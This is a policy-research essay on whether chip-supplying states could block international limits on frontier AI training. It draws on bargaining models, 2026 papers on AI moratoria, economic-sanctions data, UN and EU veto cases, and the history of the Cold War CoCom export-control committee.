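With retaliation, imposing the rule gives the leader a payoff of 10 − 2 − 9 = −1. It would do better with no restriction, so if it expects retaliation it will not impose the rule, and the supplier can again demand at least 4. Retaliation has this effect only if it reduces the leader's payoff by more than the 8 it would otherwise gain. If the restriction were worth 12, the leader would impose the rule despite the retaliation.

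The leader also has to believe the threat. Once the rule is in force, the supplier's payoff is −5, and retaliating lowers it to −8 unless the leader gives way. If the supplier loses 3 by retaliating whether or not the leader gives way, retaliating makes sense only when the leader is more than 60% likely to give way. If the supplier loses 3 only when the leader stands firm, a chance above 37.5% is enough. A supplier can therefore threaten more credibly with measures it can reverse quickly, such as suspending export licences, than with measures that damage its own industry for years.

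Whether the leader gives way depends on whether it has already spent its 2. If the 2 recurs, as with continuing enforcement and friction with allies, the leader does better by withdrawing the rule. If the 2 is already spent, keeping the rule brings the leader 10 − 9 = 1 from then on, so it should hold firm. A threat that can prevent a rule can therefore fail to reverse it. Officials who announce a rule before checking how the other side will respond may end up keeping one they would otherwise not have adopted.

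A supplier might still retaliate at a loss. If it expects several more similar rules, losing 8 once could be better than losing 5 every time. Its leaders may also have promised their public a response. Taiwan, by contrast, would have little reason to carry out a threat to withhold chips, because it depends on American protection.

### How many states have to take part

With more than one supplier, the result depends on how their efforts combine. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, distinguishes problems where states' efforts add up from problems where the least cooperative state determines the result. Reducing greenhouse gas emissions is a summed-effort problem. Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could have spread again from the last country that had it. For some problems, one state's effort is enough.

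A restriction on AI can belong to any of these types, depending on its aim. If the aim is to reduce the world's total training, a state with 2% of the computing capacity can stay out without doing much harm, unless developers move there. If the aim is to stop anyone from building a particular kind of model, one large enough data centre outside the agreement can defeat it. The second aim gives small states with spare electricity far more influence.

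Denying an input to a rival can be a weakest-link problem, in which every major supplier must take part, or a single state may be able to do it alone. To cut a developer off from high-bandwidth memory, South Korea and the United States would both have to stop selling, since the developer needs only one willing seller with enough capacity. But if the Netherlands refused to stop selling EUV machines, Japan could still keep a factory from using them by withholding its coating equipment. One country's chokepoint can therefore weaken another country's ability to block a denial. A plan to build approved, monitored data centres, however, needs every input, so any holder of a chokepoint could hold it up.

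Duncan Snidal's idea of a k-group is a way to count how many states an agreement needs. *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change* (2019) describes *k* as the minimum number of countries that can provide enough of a shared benefit for each of them to gain from cooperating. If a dominant power gains even when it acts alone, *k* is 1.

For example, suppose five states supply an input. Each state that stops selling loses 4 but brings a benefit of 1.5 to every state. If two states took part, each would receive 3, which is less than the 4 it loses. If three did, each would receive 4.5. So *k* is 3, and any three states can block the restriction by refusing, because only two would be left. The arithmetic is the same as for a qualified majority, although there is no voting rule. Some treaties include such a number in a minimum-participation clause.

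If states outside the group undercut it by replacing half of the withheld supply, each participant's decision would bring a benefit of only 0.75. It would then take six participants to cover the cost of 4, but there are only five suppliers, so no group would gain, even without a veto.

The climate talks offer some evidence for the idea. After the United States left the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, the European Union kept the treaty alive but had too small a share of emissions and of the world economy to make it effective, according to *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*. Other members' commitment then weakened. Before the Paris conference in 2015, the United States and China cooperated even though the United States was losing ground to China. Snidal had argued that this could happen because a power whose relative share is falling while its absolute size grows still receives large benefits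 and can now share the cost. The rising power also has reason to secure the other's contribution early.

The Paris Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks for a strict AI limit, because it let each country set its own target and made none of the targets binding. President Obama needed the targets to be non-binding because the US Senate would not have ratified new legal obligations. Domestic opponents in one indispensable country therefore shaped the text for everyone, which is much closer to dilution than to a successful binding agreement. Climate also differs from AI because rivals all benefit from a cooler climate, while much of the value of a lead in AI comes from the rival not having it.

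### Two models of AI restraint

Two papers from 2026 focus on the value of being ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) asks when a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every economically relevant field, would serve a state's own interests. In its model, two superpowers each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of the system, a figure based on surveys of researchers. If that happens, both states lose *C*. If the winner keeps control, winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage.

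A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ [*W* / (1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

Here *s* is the chance that a racing winner stays in control (0.85), *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and *B* measures how much racing helps. *B* is smaller when there is more uncertainty about the technology.

For two equal rivals with a winner-takes-all prize and low uncertainty, the formula implies that a mutual pause is stable only if losing control is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Below that threshold, both states race. A second formula implies that a state would pause even while its rival raced once the ratio reached about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7,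 or doubling the uncertainty, lowers the first threshold to about 0.8.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be rational and that conditions may be moving towards one. The thresholds follow from the assumptions, but the claim about the trend is much weaker because it relies on open letters, opinion polls, summit declarations and new safety institutes. None of these measures how American or Chinese leaders weigh the risk of losing control against the prospect of winning. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

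*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how a pause shortens the time a cheating country needs to catch up. Two countries pause frontier development, with one six months behind. If the trailing country secretly resumes, it advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's methods. The second source fades as the gap closes, so the country needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. But both countries' computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so catching up takes 8.61 months if the cheating starts after one year and 5.74 months if it starts after two, even though the visible gap hasn't changed.

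The catch-up time matters because it sets how long the leader has to discover the cheating and respond. In the example, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, undetected cheating 3.2, and waiting while the rival advances 0.6. Inspectors make discoveries at a rate of *m* a month, so they catch a cheat within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). A country that is caught faces an open race. To deter it, *m* has to be at least

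ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

Each unit of monitoring, *m*, costs each country 27. Neither country will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race, so *m* can be at most 0.056. Both conditions hold only if the catch-up time is at least 6.89 months. It falls below that in month 18.9 of the pause, and the agreement is then no longer viable. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement viable until month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

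The leader's threat to resume must also be credible. It is credible in the example because the leader prefers an open race (1.0) to waiting (0.6). It may not be if the race is dangerous enough. When Gan uses the much higher catastrophe risks from the scenario used for calibration, the leader would at first rather wait than race, so nothing deters cheating. An agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made a race more survivable.

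Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, so the dates are not forecasts. Even in the baseline case, a follower that overtook the frozen leader would later fall behind again, so cheating benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful. The direction of the effect is more robust than the dates, since the time to respond shrinks whenever computing capacity grows during a pause.

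### Where suppliers would enter these models

Neither model includes a supplier state. Roussel and colleagues treat computing power as one part of the gap between the two rivals. They expect additional players, by which they mean developers, to leave less room for a moratorium. In Gan's model, computing capacity grows by itself, and hardware controls only slow the follower. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's methods lengthens that time to 14.9 months.

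So neither paper can settle whether Taiwan or the Netherlands could block a pause that Washington and Beijing wanted, because showing that two developers would both gain from pausing does not account for the chipmakers who would lose orders. But supplier states could have a large effect on how long a pause lasts, because they influence how fast computing capacity grows. If capacity doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement in Gan's model would fail at month 10.9. If capacity stopped growing, Gan's equations give a catch-up time of about 15 months that would stay constant throughout the pause, so the follower's shrinking window would no longer end the agreement. A pause on training combined with a halt in chip deliveries would therefore be more durable than a pause alone, though it would require much more of the suppliers.

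The two models have different implications for whether suppliers help an agreement by cutting off the weaker rival. In Gan's main example, a wider lead gives the leader more time to respond. In the other model, it gives the weaker state more reason to race. If *C* is 2, equal rivals can sustain a mutual pause because their threshold is 1.6. If one side then gains a lead that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 73%, the other side's threshold rises to 2.8, so the weaker state would race and the leader would race in response. Gan acknowledges a similar effect. The agreement would fail at month 10.8 if the leader could expect 55% of the control in an open race instead of half. Export controls on the weaker side could therefore make a later pause either easier or harder, and the theory does not yet establish which effect is larger.

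A supplier's bargaining position also depends on whether the developers agree. While the United States restricts sales and China buys, a supplier has a large customer and a powerful state that may back its refusal. If both wanted a pause, the supplier would have few other customers as large, and both could punish it for undercutting them. It might still sell to a third developer, which would spoil a weakest-link restriction but barely affect a summed-effort one.

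### What the theory predicts

Several of these results can be checked against cases, but no one observes the payoffs directly, and it is easy to choose them afterward to fit the outcome.

- Where a leader can impose a rule cheaply, suppliers should join for little or no compensation and may complain about it afterwards. Large payments to a supplier that the leader could easily have coerced would count against this.
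- Objectors should more often win delays and exemptions than stop a restriction outright, provided the leader values their support.
- Retaliation should work when it costs the leader more than the restriction is worth, and threats should succeed more often before a rule takes effect than after the leader has paid for it.
- Holders of chokepoints should get better terms than suppliers with close substitutes, even when the second group does more business in AI.
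- A single outsider should be able to defeat a ban on building a certain kind of model, but not a limit on total training, unless the training moves to its territory.
- Supplier states should find it hardest to block a restriction that the United States and China both support. If a supplier stopped one anyway, without help from either, the theory would have underestimated how much a chokepoint is worth.

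## Statistics on economic sanctions: refusal, evasion and vetoes

Economic sanctions provide the largest record of governments trying to get other governments to stop selling something. Researchers have catalogued well over a thousand cases since 1945, enough to compare some of the theory's predictions with averages. Sanctions most closely resemble controls on chips and chipmaking tools, where several suppliers stop selling to one customer. They are less like a cap on training. States that impose sanctions give up some trade until the target concedes, whereas states that adopt a cap give up an activity of their own, with no target whose concession would end the cap. That probably makes a cap harder to sustain, although each member would see its rivals giving up the same thing.

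### What counts as a success

Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the dataset that most early studies used. They score how far the sender (the state imposing sanctions) got the policy it wanted and how much the sanctions contributed. Hufbauer calls these standards tolerant in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, because a partly achieved goal can count as a success. By that measure, 76 of 224 episodes (34%) between 1914 and 2014 succeeded. The political scientist Robert Pape reviewed the 40 successes in an earlier edition and accepted only five, mainly because he thought that in many of the others military force had settled the outcome or the target had never conceded.

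A newer dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), has 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) reports a success rate of 27% for all cases, or 37.5% for those with a known outcome, if success means that the target gave in at least partly. If negotiated settlements also count, the rates rise to 41% and 56%. A third collection, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, covers 1,325 cases from 1950 to 2022. It judges success largely from official statements, which gives governments some room to overstate their success.

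TIES also includes 567 threats that the sender never carried out. Under its broader definition of success, 262 of the 576 successes came before anyone imposed a sanction, so a dataset of imposed sanctions leaves out many of the easiest successes. A count of refusals by supplier states would miss similar cases, because a supplier that gives way after a private warning never refuses publicly.

### Whether larger coalitions do better

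By 2000, at least four studies had found that cooperation among the states imposing sanctions was lowest in the successful cases, although governments usually assume that sanctions work better when more states join. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, looked for the reason in 110 episodes from the Hufbauer dataset, which then ended in 1990. The main state imposing sanctions got no cooperation from other states in 61 of these episodes, and it got cooperation coded as "significant" in only ten.

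Drezner separated coalitions backed by an international organisation from ad hoc ones. The table uses his coefficients to compare each kind with a state acting alone without such backing. It shows differences in the size of the target's concessions, measured in standard deviations of the variation that his other variables don't explain.

| Level of cooperation | Ad hoc coalition | Coalition backed by an organisation |
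|---|---|---|
| Minor | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Modest | −1.2 | +0.2 |
| Significant | −1.8 | +0.5 |

Ad hoc coalitions do much worse than a single sender. Drezner concludes that coalitions backed by an organisation do significantly better than a single sender, but on these estimates the gain is small, and the organisation mainly offsets the disadvantage of acting as a coalition.

The table somewhat understates the effect of coalitions, because it holds constant the economic cost to the target, and raising that cost is a main reason to recruit allies. Drezner estimates that each step up in cooperation costs the target about another 0.7% of its gross national product. Including this effect changes the bottom row to about −1.3 and +0.9. Those figures still depend heavily on the ten episodes with significant cooperation, so they could easily be far off.

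Research with TIES reached the opposite conclusion about coalitions in general. *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) used the first version of TIES, with 888 cases, and found that multilateral sanctions succeed more often than unilateral ones. In the expanded version, 51% of multilateral sanctions succeed under the strict definition, compared with 31% of unilateral ones. These percentages don't adjust for differences between the two groups of cases.

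The disagreement may come partly from the period studied. Hufbauer's later figures cover all US sanctions and, separately, those the United States imposed alone, so subtracting the second group from the first gives the record of the United States acting with others.

| US sanctions | Alone | With others |
|---|---|---|
| 1914–1969 | 10 of 19 succeeded (53%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| 1970–2014 | 11 of 54 (20%) | 25 of 57 (44%) |

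The United States did better alone in the first period but much better with partners in the second. An updated version of the dataset behind the original puzzle therefore shows the opposite pattern, at least for the United States. A likely explanation is that targets could more easily replace American goods as other economies grew. The earlier period might be the better guide for inputs that only American firms supply, such as some chip design software.

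Another explanation is that governments may only go to the trouble of building a coalition over serious disputes, in which the target is least willing to concede. Drezner found little sign of this when he tested whether coalitions formed more often in disputes over territory or between hostile states. But he found more cooperation when another government helped the target, so coalitions may still have faced harder cases than single senders.

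The number of demands could matter too. *Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success* (Miers and Morgan, 2002) argues theoretically, using spatial models like Tsebelis's with several issues at once, that when a coalition makes several demands, its members care about different ones, and the target may be able to satisfy some members and isolate the rest. *Instrumental or Symbolic* (Walentek, 2019) reports that Bapat and Morgan's results fit this argument. Multilateral sanctions worked best when they involved a single issue or when an organisation coordinated several issues, though the data contained few multilateral cases with more than one issue. A chip restriction meant to slow military AI, protect American firms and win trade concessions would be more exposed to this tactic than one with a single stated purpose.

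The two camps come closest to agreeing on the importance of organisations. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested how well the factors proposed in earlier studies held up under different statistical models. Involvement of an international institution and severe costs to the target were consistently important.

### How an organisation holds a coalition together

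Drezner describes a grain embargo that collapsed through the kind of defection an organisation has to prevent. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter restricted American grain sales to it. Eight days later, Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community pledged to limit their own sales and not to exploit the embargo. Within days the Soviet Union offered Argentina 25% more than the market price, and Argentina dropped out, signing a five-year supply deal in April 1980. Australia and then Canada increased their sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes of grain that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

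The dataset codes cooperation in this case as fairly high because it records what states promised at the start. Drezner calls it backsliding when states later leave. Each departure makes the remaining members' sacrifice less useful, so a target that expects departures has reason to wait. He found less evidence that private smuggling was to blame, since the estimated cost to the target rose from about 1% of national product with no cooperation to 3.6% with significant cooperation.

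An organisation can reduce backsliding by paying members that are tempted to leave, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. It also lets members check that the others are still complying, and it can protect a government from critics at home. Japan was reluctant to sanction North Korea in 1993–94 without UN backing, partly because its political parties had embarrassing financial links to an association of Korean residents. A UN mandate would have made sanctions easier to defend.

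In Walentek's simple model of repeated contact, cooperation can last when the chance of two states meeting again is at least *c*/*b*, where *c* is what joining costs a state and *b* is what it gains from its partner's participation. With a cost of 4 and a benefit of 10, that chance must be at least 40%. In his statistical test, which also used TIES, states were more likely to impose sanctions together if they had a record of complying with earlier ones and had spent more years in an organisation that coordinates them. By this reasoning, the Netherlands and Japan, which have worked with the United States in many bodies for decades, should be easier to keep in a chip coalition than the Emirates or Malaysia.

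Some international organisations help sanctions succeed more than others. In *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success of Economic Sanctions* (Cato Unbound, 2014), the political scientist Bryan Early draws on his work with Robert Spice to attribute the difference partly to size. Larger organisations include more of the states that could undercut the sanctions, but they also have more members with reasons to weaken them. Hufbauer argues that in coalitions generally, the search for agreement can dilute the measures.

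### Third states that keep trading

Argentina had promised to take part, but Early mainly studies states that never join and instead increase their trade with the target. In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), he distinguishes governments that give a target aid, usually for political reasons, as the Soviet Union did for Cuba, from countries whose firms trade with it for profit, such as the United Arab Emirates, which became a trading hub for Iran. Early finds that both kinds of support make American sanctions less likely to succeed, and that the trade for profit often comes from allies of the United States. An ally can be confident that Washington will not punish it too harshly, and it usually has the ports, banks and trade links that the business needs.

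Drezner's regressions give weaker support. Help for the target from another government is associated with smaller concessions, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero effect. His variable records only whether another government assisted the target, so it would miss most commercial trade of the kind Early examines.

A state's alliance with Washington therefore does little to predict whether it will undercut an AI restriction. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, is an American partner with good trade connections, as it was when it became a hub for trade that undercut sanctions on Iran.

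Export controls aim to keep a product away from a target whether or not the target changes policy, so the amount that still arrives is a better measure of them than the share of targets that concede. Russia is the best recent test, because the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all restricted chip sales to it in 2022. Researchers at the Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods", mostly electronics of the types found in its weapons, in the first ten months of 2023. That was only around 10% less than before the restrictions. Much of the trade passed through sellers in mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, and a large part of the goods came from companies based in the countries that had imposed the controls.

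The restrictions did raise prices. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the price of export-controlled goods sold by China to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024, while similar goods sold to other countries rose by 9%. The controls seem mainly to have made these goods more expensive for Russia rather than cutting off its supply.

Advanced AI processors are probably easier to control than these components. A missile may need a few dozen ordinary chips that distributors sell by the million, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of expensive processors in one place. Processors can still be smuggled, and a state that only wants to run existing models needs far fewer. The Russian case also shows that a coalition can look complete and still be circumvented. Every major producer of advanced chips outside China took part, but third states undid much of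 the effect by buying the goods and reselling them.

### Vetoes in the Security Council

Between 2008 and September 2026, permanent members of the UN Security Council vetoed at least eight draft resolutions that would have imposed, threatened or renewed sanctions, or extended the work of the experts who monitor them. The drafts concerned Zimbabwe, Syria (twice), Yemen, North Korea (twice), Mali and Iran. Russia voted against all eight and China joined it in five. Western members have also protected countries they traded with. On one day in April 1981, Britain, France and the United States vetoed four drafts on sanctions against South Africa over its occupation of Namibia.

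Veto counts understate how often the Council fails to act. Sponsors often drop drafts they expect to lose, and some drafts fail for lack of votes. In December 2016 an American proposal for an arms embargo on South Sudan received seven votes, two short of the nine it needed, while the other eight members abstained.

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the Security Council makes no decision. The sanctions on Mali had to be renewed every year, so Russia's veto in August 2023 ended them. The sanctions on North Korea have no expiry date, but the mandate of the UN experts monitoring them had one, so Russia's veto in March 2024 ended 14 years of expert monitoring and left the sanctions in force. British and American diplomats have accused Russia of protecting its own dealings with North Korea, which Britain says include buying ballistic missiles for the war in Ukraine. Eleven governments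 later set up a monitoring team outside the UN, where no permanent member can veto it, but the team has no UN mandate.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran contained a "snapback" rule that let a permanent member of the Council use its veto to bring sanctions back, but not to block their return. The Council had lifted its sanctions on Iran in Resolution 2231. If any party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

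Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four votes in September, so it failed without a veto, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the procedure had been invalid and that the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025.

Russia and China then obstructed the parts of the system that still needed agreement. The Iran sanctions committee could not work because Council members could not agree on a chair, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). In April 2026, Russia and China rejected all eight experts proposed for the committee's monitoring panel. The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions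 panel in contentious session* (2026).

On 17 September the United States proposed extending that mandate for another year. The draft won 11 votes, but Russia and China vetoed it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. It would not have added any sanctions, and its defeat did not lift any. Governments that recognise the sanctions hold that they still freeze Iranian assets and ban arms deals, as Business Standard's *Russia, China veto US proposal to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* explains. The committee had never approved any members for the panel, so the main effect of ending it was to remove the chance that its experts would start work. France said it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions, and one possibility is another monitoring team outside the UN.

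An AI agreement could apply the snapback idea by keeping its limits in force unless members vote to relax them. The Iranian case suggests that inspectors, budgets and committee chairs would also need to continue by default, because opponents can block any part that needs fresh consent. Even then, a government that considers the limits void can ignore them, and a major developer or chip supplier that ignored them could defeat them in practice.

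Most supplier states also have little power to block a restriction in the Security Council. The United States and China have vetoes, but the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Taiwan do not, and Taiwan is not a UN member. Taking a restriction through the Council would give the strongest formal power to the two main developers.

### Unanimity in the European Union

EU sanctions need the consent of all 27 member states, and most EU sanctions on Russia come up for renewal every six months. If an AI restriction were proposed as an EU sanction, the Netherlands and Germany could each veto it, but so could members that supply nothing important to frontier AI.

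Hungary has used this rule more than any other member in recent years, mostly to gain exemptions and delay. After Hungary objected, the EU exempted oil delivered by pipeline from its 2022 ban on Russian oil. This fits the theory's prediction that objectors win changes to a restriction more often than they block it.

The other members have also found ways to avoid the unanimity rule. In December 2025 they used an emergency economic power, which needs only a qualified majority, to freeze about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets for as long as necessary. Until then, one state could have released the money by refusing a six-monthly renewal. In January 2026 the EU adopted a phased ban on Russian gas as trade and energy law, although Hungary and Slovakia voted against it. Both measures required a legal basis that allows decisions by qualified majority. One might well exist for AI chips,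 because the EU already regulates exports of sensitive goods under its trade powers.

Belgium had more success without a formal veto. Most of the frozen Russian assets in the EU are held at Euroclear, a financial company in Brussels, and the European Commission wanted to use them to finance a loan to Ukraine. Belgium feared it would have to repay the money if Russia won a legal challenge, and asked for guarantees that other members were unwilling to give in full. A qualified majority might have overruled Belgium, but EU leaders chose not to force the plan on the country holding the assets. At their December 2025 summit they agreed instead to borrow €90 billion jointly.

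## Archives of the Cold War export-control committee and its successor

The closest precedent for today's chip controls is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States and its allies limited sales of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. It operated from January 1950 until its members disbanded it in 1994. Governments have since released many of the telegrams and memoranda behind its early decisions, so historians can compare what officials said privately with what they told the public.

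### A committee in which everyone had a veto

CoCom had no treaty. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1979), written for the US Congress, says the founders probably never put their understanding in writing. The United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg started the committee. West Germany, Japan and others had joined by 1953, and it eventually had 17 members. Members met secretly in Paris and applied the committee's decisions through their own licensing laws. CoCom could not punish a member that ignored its decisions. West German officials thought a formal organisation would probably collapse, because national parliaments would have to debate the embargo openly and France, among others, would refuse to acknowledge it.

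The committee kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and machine tools. Most arguments were about the industrial list, which had three grades. Members agreed not to sell List I goods to the Soviet bloc, to limit the quantity of List II goods, and to report their sales of List III goods.

Decisions had to be unanimous, so a member that wanted to keep trading an item could stop the others from adding it to a list. Once the item was on List I, a member that wanted to sell it needed everyone's consent, either to delete it or to allow a one-time exception. The strictest state, usually the United States, could then block the sale.

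A government could also declare a "national interest exception" and sell despite a refusal. A State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that members had done this only about 12 times in 30 years. More often they kept awkward sales away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

### Who prevailed over the lists

List I grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 270 two years later. Historians disagree about why the allies accepted this, and *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a history of British export controls, summarises their explanations. The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson argued that the United States pressed its allies into cooperating by implicitly threatening to withhold aid. Others emphasise that American officials were divided over whether to coerce allies. The trade economist Chad Bown (2023), whose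 view is closer to Adler-Karlsson's, holds that unanimity was easy at first because Europe and Japan depended on American money.

*Trade as a strategic weapon* (Mastanduno, 1988) uses State Department records to argue that the department opposed coercion and that its view ultimately determined US policy. It also cites documents from 1950 and 1951 on how the Korean War made Western Europeans more willing to restrict trade.

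In the Battle Act of 1951, Congress explicitly threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, unless the president found that ending it would harm US security. No president ever cut off aid under the act, and officials used CoCom's exceptions to justify continuing the aid.

The aid figures partly support Mastanduno. American aid to Western Europe fell from $6.3 billion in 1949 to $2.9 billion in 1951, while List I tripled in length. Fear of war explains that timing better than money does. But until 1955 aid still exceeded Western Europe's entire trade with the East, and the threat of losing it may have carried more weight once Congress had written that threat into law.

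Britain tested the arrangement in the winter of 1953–54 by asking for much shorter lists. Mastanduno gives the result from US records.

| Industrial list | Before August 1954 | After |
|---|---|---|
| List I (embargo) | 270 | 167 |
| List II (limited quantities) | 80 | 23 |
| List III (watched) | 124 | 62 |
| Total | 474 | 252 |

The United States had controlled another 113 items by itself. After the agreement, it cut its own list to about the length of CoCom's, so the trading states changed American policy as well as the common rules.

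Washington got better enforcement in return. Britain would introduce "transaction" controls on embargoed goods that British traders bought abroad and sold to the Soviet bloc, according to a July 1954 telegram published by the U.S. State Department. The Dutch had refused to control goods passing through their ports until Britain took this step, according to a document released by the CIA. Trade minister Peter Thorneycroft told the British Parliament that countries with free transit would now introduce controls too, but that the allies had not yet agreed on ships (Hansard, 1954). Harold Wilson, for the opposition, warned that Britain risked losing large orders to other countries.

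The United States could formally have vetoed every deletion from the list, but a veto would have had little effect if Britain was willing to license the goods anyway. An American assessment from the period, also in the U.S. State Department records, found that most participating governments thought the controls weakened Soviet power too little to justify the lost trade and the political trouble at home. The United States seems to have accepted a shorter list because it expected members to enforce it.

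Britain didn't get everything it wanted. A British trade official wrote in 1955 that his office had long favoured freeing radioactive isotopes from control but had kept the restrictions "for political reasons". But reductions continued. Time's *Cutting the List* reported that in 1958, after five months of argument, members cut the embargo list from 181 items to 118 and dropped the limits on quantities. The allies' repeated gains fit the prediction that objectors win exemptions and delays more often than they stop a restriction.

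### What the exception figures leave out

By the 1970s, most bargaining was about exceptions to the embargo. Members submitted about 5,300 requests between 1974 and 1977 and had 101 refused, or about 2%. The United States objected in 30 of the 31 refusals in 1977. It was the member most committed to the embargo, but it also requested the most exceptions, about 42% of the four-year total, partly because American exporters dominated the market for computers, which made up much of the embargo list. No American request appears among the recorded refusals.

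The low refusal rate understates how much trade the veto prevented. In 1976 members withdrew requests worth $187 million, more than the $162 million they had approved, and only about $1 million of the withdrawn total was American. Some of those deals may have failed for commercial reasons, but governments also had reason to withdraw requests they expected to be refused. Delay could also prevent sales. The rules called for a decision within 18 days, and the United States missed this deadline more often than any other member. French officials suspected that members objected to a sale until their own firms could offer the same product. The Office of Technology Assessment found little evidence for such charges but considered the suspicion itself damaging.

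CoCom probably slowed the Soviet Union somewhat. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) cites a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. It also cites a later Pentagon calculation that Soviet acquisition of Western technology cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Soviet intelligence obtained much of the technology through theft, bribery and dummy companies, which required no member to vote against a control. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy's failure to absorb what it obtained mattered more than the controls did. CoCom may therefore look more effective than it would have been against a more capable target.

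### The pipeline sanctions of 1982

In 1962, the United States tried to obstruct a Soviet pipeline by asking its allies to stop selling large steel pipe. It made the request through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom, the export-control committee. West Germany, over which the United States had more political leverage, forced its companies to cancel contracts. Britain, Italy and Japan continued selling, and the pipeline was only about a year late.

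The next dispute concerned a pipeline from Siberia that would triple Soviet gas exports to Western Europe. The Soviet Union needed European and Japanese equipment and Western bank loans to finish it on time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982). CoCom did not prohibit the sale of this equipment. After Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying the project. European companies could still make the equipment from American designs, so on 18 June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign firms working under American licences (Congressional Research Service, 1982) and to foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

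On 22 July the French government ordered a French company to deliver the equipment anyway, according to a contemporary news report reproduced in Past Daily's *France Defiant Over Proposed Pipeline*. Britain, West Germany and Italy also said they would defy the rules. By September the US government was preparing sanctions against a British firm, John Brown Engineering, whose equipment was already being loaded onto a Soviet freighter in Scotland, according to a report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Pipeline Vote* described opposition at home, where the House of Representatives was about to vote on overturning Reagan's policy.

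Reagan withdrew the sanctions on 13 November. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told Parliament that he had lifted them "in their entirety", according to Hansard's *Soviet Pipeline Sanctions*. Reagan said he could lift them because the allies had agreed on a plan for trade with the Soviet bloc. President Mitterrand replied that France had no part in any such agreement, as Papers Past's *France remains apart from gasline accord* reported. The other allies' commitments were too vague for all the parties to agree that a deal existed.

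The theory set out earlier predicts that retaliation seldom reverses a rule once the leader has absorbed the damage from imposing it. Here, though, the damage was still growing, because each shipment obliged Washington to punish another allied firm. Washington also gained almost nothing from the sanctions, since the equipment was still leaving Europe. Reagan had ended the embargo on American grain the year before, and Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, argues that this weakened the case for asking European workers to bear the cost of the sanctions.

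### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a state-owned Norwegian company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that CoCom prohibited. It went to a Leningrad shipyard, which used it to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had earlier refused to sell, but according to Lind and Mastanduno it reconsidered after learning that French firms were supplying similar machines. One member's breach led to another's, much as Argentina's departure from the grain embargo encouraged Australia and Canada to follow.

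The sale became a public scandal in 1987. The chairman and president of Toshiba's parent company resigned, and Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal strategic exports from three years to five. Norway adopted a new export-control law. In 1988 the US Congress barred federal agencies from buying from the two parent companies for three years, with exceptions, and banned imports from the subsidiaries that had made the sale.

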